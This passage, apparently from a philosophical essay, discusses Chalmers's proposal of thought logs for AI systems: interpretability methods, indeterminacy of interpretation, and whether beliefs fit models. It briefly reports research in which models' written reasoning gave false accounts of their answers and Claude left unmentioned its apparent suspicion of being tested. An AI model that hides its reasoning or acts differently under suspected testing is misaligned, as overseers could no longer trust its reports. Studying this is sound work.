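| Probes on the Othello network | Whether a chosen proposition about the board is represented | A proposition that works like a belief, but no goals |
| Propositional probes | Combinations such as "Greg lives in Italy" | A proposition of a kind chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of active features | Mostly concepts |
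| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Concepts, without how they combine |
| Activation oracles | Answers to questions | Propositions and attitudes, often unreliable |
| Natural language autoencoders | Free descriptions | Propositions and attitudes, with some false details |

The methods that produce the most complete descriptions are also the hardest to check. The Othello probe gives only one fact about one square, but researchers can test it thoroughly. A description that says Claude suspects something gives both the content and the attitude, but researchers can test it only indirectly.

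### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, and reading these sentences seems much easier than interpreting activations. Chalmers saw this written reasoning as a possible thought log, but warned that it could be inaccurate and incomplete. He cited a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning was often a false account of why they had answered as they did.

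Newer evidence suggests that models often rely on the steps they write out. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active word-like representations in Sonnet 4.5 and gave it school mathematics problems. It did much better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it didn't have to hold the intermediate results internally. Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings people can learn as much from the written reasoning as from an oracle.

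But models can leave important things out. Claude didn't mention its apparent suspicion that it was being tested. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had expressed a preference between two options, and the researchers then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" scored highly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. So what a model writes can be a useful guide to how it reached an answer, but the absence of something from its text is poor evidence that the model didn't represent it.

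### Whether there is one correct interpretation

A thought log would be less informative if several incompatible logs fitted a system equally well. This worry goes back to W. V. Quine's 1960 book *Word and Object*. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is one there is the other. Quine argues that no evidence about the speaker's behaviour would settle which translation is correct.

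Donald Davidson and David Lewis extended the problem to beliefs and desires. An interpreter needs to know what someone's words mean to work out his beliefs from what he says, but she needs to know his beliefs to work out what his words mean. Inferring beliefs or desires from actions is similarly difficult, because what someone does depends on both together.

Sam's choice shows how serious this could be. On our earlier figures, opening the red tin was worth 8 to him and opening the blue one −1. Suppose an eccentric interpreter keeps the same costs of reaching the tins but thinks that Sam *hates* biscuits, so that getting one is worth −10 instead of 10, and that his credence in the red tin is 0.1 instead of 0.9. She calculates:

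- Red tin: 0.1 × (−10) − 1 = −2
- Blue tin: 0.9 × (−10) − 2 = −11

The red tin is still better by 9. Whenever we say that Sam's credence is *p*, she says it is 1 − *p*, and her value for each tin is exactly 10 lower than ours. So she always predicts the same choice as we do. If Sam could also do nothing, she would only have to add that he dislikes doing nothing by 10.

Our interpretation is obviously better than hers, but it doesn't fit Sam's choices any better. She has to say that seeing the biscuits go into the red tin convinced him they were probably in the blue one. If we put a biscuit in his hand and he kept it, she would have to say that he thought his hand was empty. To rule out her interpretation, we need to assume that Sam's beliefs generally fit his evidence. Davidson's version of this assumption is the *principle of charity*, under which an interpreter should assume that people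 are largely rational and mostly right.

A 2026 conference paper, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies the problem to Chalmers's thought log. It argues that even with such assumptions, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an AI system equally well. The log would then depend partly on its writer's choices, not just on facts about the system. The paper offers two solutions. We could reject *interpretivism*, the view that the best interpretation of a system determines what it believes, or find stricter constraints that leave only one interpretation.

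Stricter constraints may be hard to justify for an AI system. We expect Sam to believe what we would believe in his place because he has eyes and a memory like ours. Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI systems may be quite unlike human psychology, but he expects them to obey something like Fodor's rule connecting belief and desire. The eccentric interpreter's account of Sam also fits that rule, so the rule can't show that she is wrong.

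Chalmers can reject interpretivism more easily because he also considers theories on which a state's content depends on what normally produces it and what it then does. In the Othello network, training connected a certain pattern of activations with black pieces on a certain square, and changing the pattern changes the network's moves. This gives researchers a reason to say what the pattern represents before they say anything about the network's goals. They can then use these belief-like states and the network's choices to work out what it is trying to do. The same approach rules out the eccentric interpreter's reading, because seeing biscuits in the red tin normally produces the state she describes as a belief that they are in the blue one.

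It won't remove every ambiguity, as the disputes over the frog showed, and it may require facts about a system's training and surroundings as well as its current activations. Davidson thought some of the remaining ambiguity was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That seems right for rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, since it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on the difference. But the ambiguity would not be harmless if, according to one log, a system wanted to cause harm and thought its action would cause it, while according to another, it wanted to prevent harm and thought its action would prevent it. Either combination of belief and goal would explain the same action, so researchers need evidence about the belief from a source other than the action.

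### Whether propositions are the right unit

Thought logs may have a deeper problem, because some systems may not have states that match any proposition well. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories even for people. These categories might fit an AI system even less well.

Attempts to edit a model's beliefs offer some evidence. Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations in a language model that seemed to represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris, and edited the model to say it was in Rome. The edited model even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But Chalmers reports that the change was fragile. When later researchers gave the model a sentence about a tower in Rome to complete, it didn't supply "Eiffel". Someone who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could use the belief in both directions. The edit seems to have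 changed something narrower than a belief, such as what the model says after the words "Eiffel Tower".

Models also answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it. Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to. A log that recorded either a definite belief or no belief in such a case would be wrong. Adding credences, or degrees of confidence, to the log would help only if the model's answers varied as a steady credence would predict.

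Some evidence also supports the other side. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a mixture of two country names, as if a word were partly "France" and partly "China". In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other. This suggests that the middle layers use fairly discrete concepts, one of the features Camp associates with propositional structure. It doesn't show that the concepts combine as the parts of a sentence do.

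Chalmers replies that researchers can refine the categories as they learn more, and that his generalized attitudes already cover contents that aren't like sentences. He thinks that even if "belief" and "desire" turn out to be poor terms for AI systems, it will be hard to explain those systems without attributing to them something like a model of the world and a goal. This is a reasonable defence of explaining systems by what they represent, though he concedes that an ordinary that-clause may not be the best way to state what a system represents.

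A that-clause can also leave out how the system can use what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in which every line had about the same length. When the model continued a passage, it started new lines at about the right point, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Replacing the representations of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65", but the same replacement did not change where it ended its lines.

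In both cases, the model had information about the length of the line. A thought log might record each time that the model represented the line as 46 characters long, and the entry would be true in some sense. But when someone asked, the information was in a form that the model could report or use in further reasoning. Otherwise, it was more like the rules of grammar that speakers follow but can't state. The researchers could distinguish the two cases only by looking at the mechanism.
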